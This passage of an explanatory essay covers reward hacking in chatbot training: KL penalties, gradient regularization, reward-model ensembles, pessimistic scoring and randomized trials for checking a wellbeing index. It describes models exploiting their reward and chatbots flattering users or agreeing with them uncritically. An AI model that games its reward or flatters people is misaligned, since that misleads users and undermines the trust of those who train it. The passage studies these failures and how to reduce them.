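The penalty can also do harm if the starting model behaves badly, because it keeps the model close to that behaviour. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training made a model less likely to exploit its reward. A stronger KL penalty removed this benefit by pulling the model back towards its starting behaviour, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Similarly, if a company's current chatbot flatters people, a strong penalty will help preserve the flattery.

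*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another restraint, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly, because the reward model tends to be more accurate for such policies. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including one in which a GPT model judged the replies.

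*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) addresses the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. It replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of rare replies with extreme scores.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

A company can train several reward models and average their scores, which is called an ensemble. If the models make different mistakes, a reply that fools one of them may not fool the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for *J* models, each with error variance σ² and with an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

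variance = σ² (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They also had five models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the models' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than the models managed individually. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so there were few correct answers to find. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

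An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose every model scores flattering replies 2 points too high. The scores would look the same if flattering replies really were 2 points better, so the company can't distinguish the two cases without an outside measure, such as users' later wellbeing. Five models trained on first-week mood could give nearly the same scores and all be wrong about users' wellbeing in the third month.

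Pessimistic scoring lowers a reply's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes how researchers have used ensembles to do this. A company might use the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical replies. The network makes larger errors on unusual replies, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the score. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answer when a language model wrote 512 candidates for each problem:

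| Problems | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, although Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K. But on the two less familiar sets, they got the best results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. Much of the penalty's benefit on those two sets seems to have come from relying less on the reward model.

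The benefit of penalizing unusual replies may not carry over from mathematics problems to advice about personal problems. A typical answer to a mathematics problem has a reasonable chance of being right, but a chatbot's typical reply to someone complaining about her husband may be to agree with her. The penalty would allow that agreement and discourage a frank answer that might help her more.

### Comparing predicted and measured effects

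The most direct check is to train a chatbot on the surrogate, randomly assign people to the new version or the previous one, and wait. Suppose a company's current chatbot is version A. Its index predicts the three-month WHO-5 from a user's first two weeks, and it trains version B to raise that index. With invented numbers, one cycle might go like this:

1. Before the trial, the company decides that it will release B only if the results rule out an average loss of more than 0.5 points on the WHO-5.
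2. It randomly assigns users to A or B and keeps them on that version for three months. In each group, 10,000 people complete the final questionnaire.
3. After two weeks, the index is 2.0 points higher in the B group. This is the predicted long-term difference.
4. After three months, the measured WHO-5 is 0.6 points higher in the B group. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% confidence interval is 0.05 to 1.15.
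5. The company can release B, but the index overstated its benefit by 1.4 points, which is too much to put down to chance. It must refit the index before training on it again.

The company has to find out what the index missed. Subtracting 1.4 points from every prediction would not fix the index, because training would still favour the same replies. The company now has early measurements and long-term outcomes for both versions, so it can compare people who had the same index value but used different versions. If B's users saw their friends less, for example, the company adds a measure of that, refits the index to the data from both groups, and trains version C.

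*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) offers some support for refitting. In its experiments, repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback tended to reduce overoptimization, though the gains in performance shrank over time. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far training could go, while other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. That is a reason to train C from A rather than B. The experiments concerned people's preferences between replies, which are much easier to collect than three-month wellbeing scores.

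The company then compares C with B in another trial of the same size. Suppose the refitted index predicts a gain of 1.2 points. The right decision depends on the measured difference:

| Measured difference, C minus B | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 0.45 to 1.55 | Release C |
| −0.1 | −0.65 to 0.45 | Keep B, because a loss of more than 0.5 is still possible |
| −0.7 | −1.25 to −0.15 | Keep B and stop training on this index |

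In the second case, the company set out to rule out harm and failed, although the trial has not shown that C harms anyone. In the third, even the refitted index predicted a gain for a version that makes people worse off. The company should not train on the index again until it can explain the error and has tested that explanation in a new trial.

The average should not be the only reason to stop. If 5% of participants are severely lonely at the start, each group has only 500 of them, and the confidence interval for their average difference extends about 2.5 points either way. To detect smaller harms, the company would need to recruit many more lonely people. It should also have an independent board that can end the trial early if one version leads to more suicidal crises, as the CAST safety board did when deaths rose.

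The comparison can also be biased if unhappy users of one version are less likely to answer the questionnaire. Response rates would give some warning of this, but they wouldn't show whether a version had changed how people describe their lives.

Each cycle takes more than three months, so a company could complete at most three a year. OpenAI was updating GPT‑4o about every ten weeks. To test every major version this way, a company would have to release versions less often or keep a random group of users on an older version for much longer.
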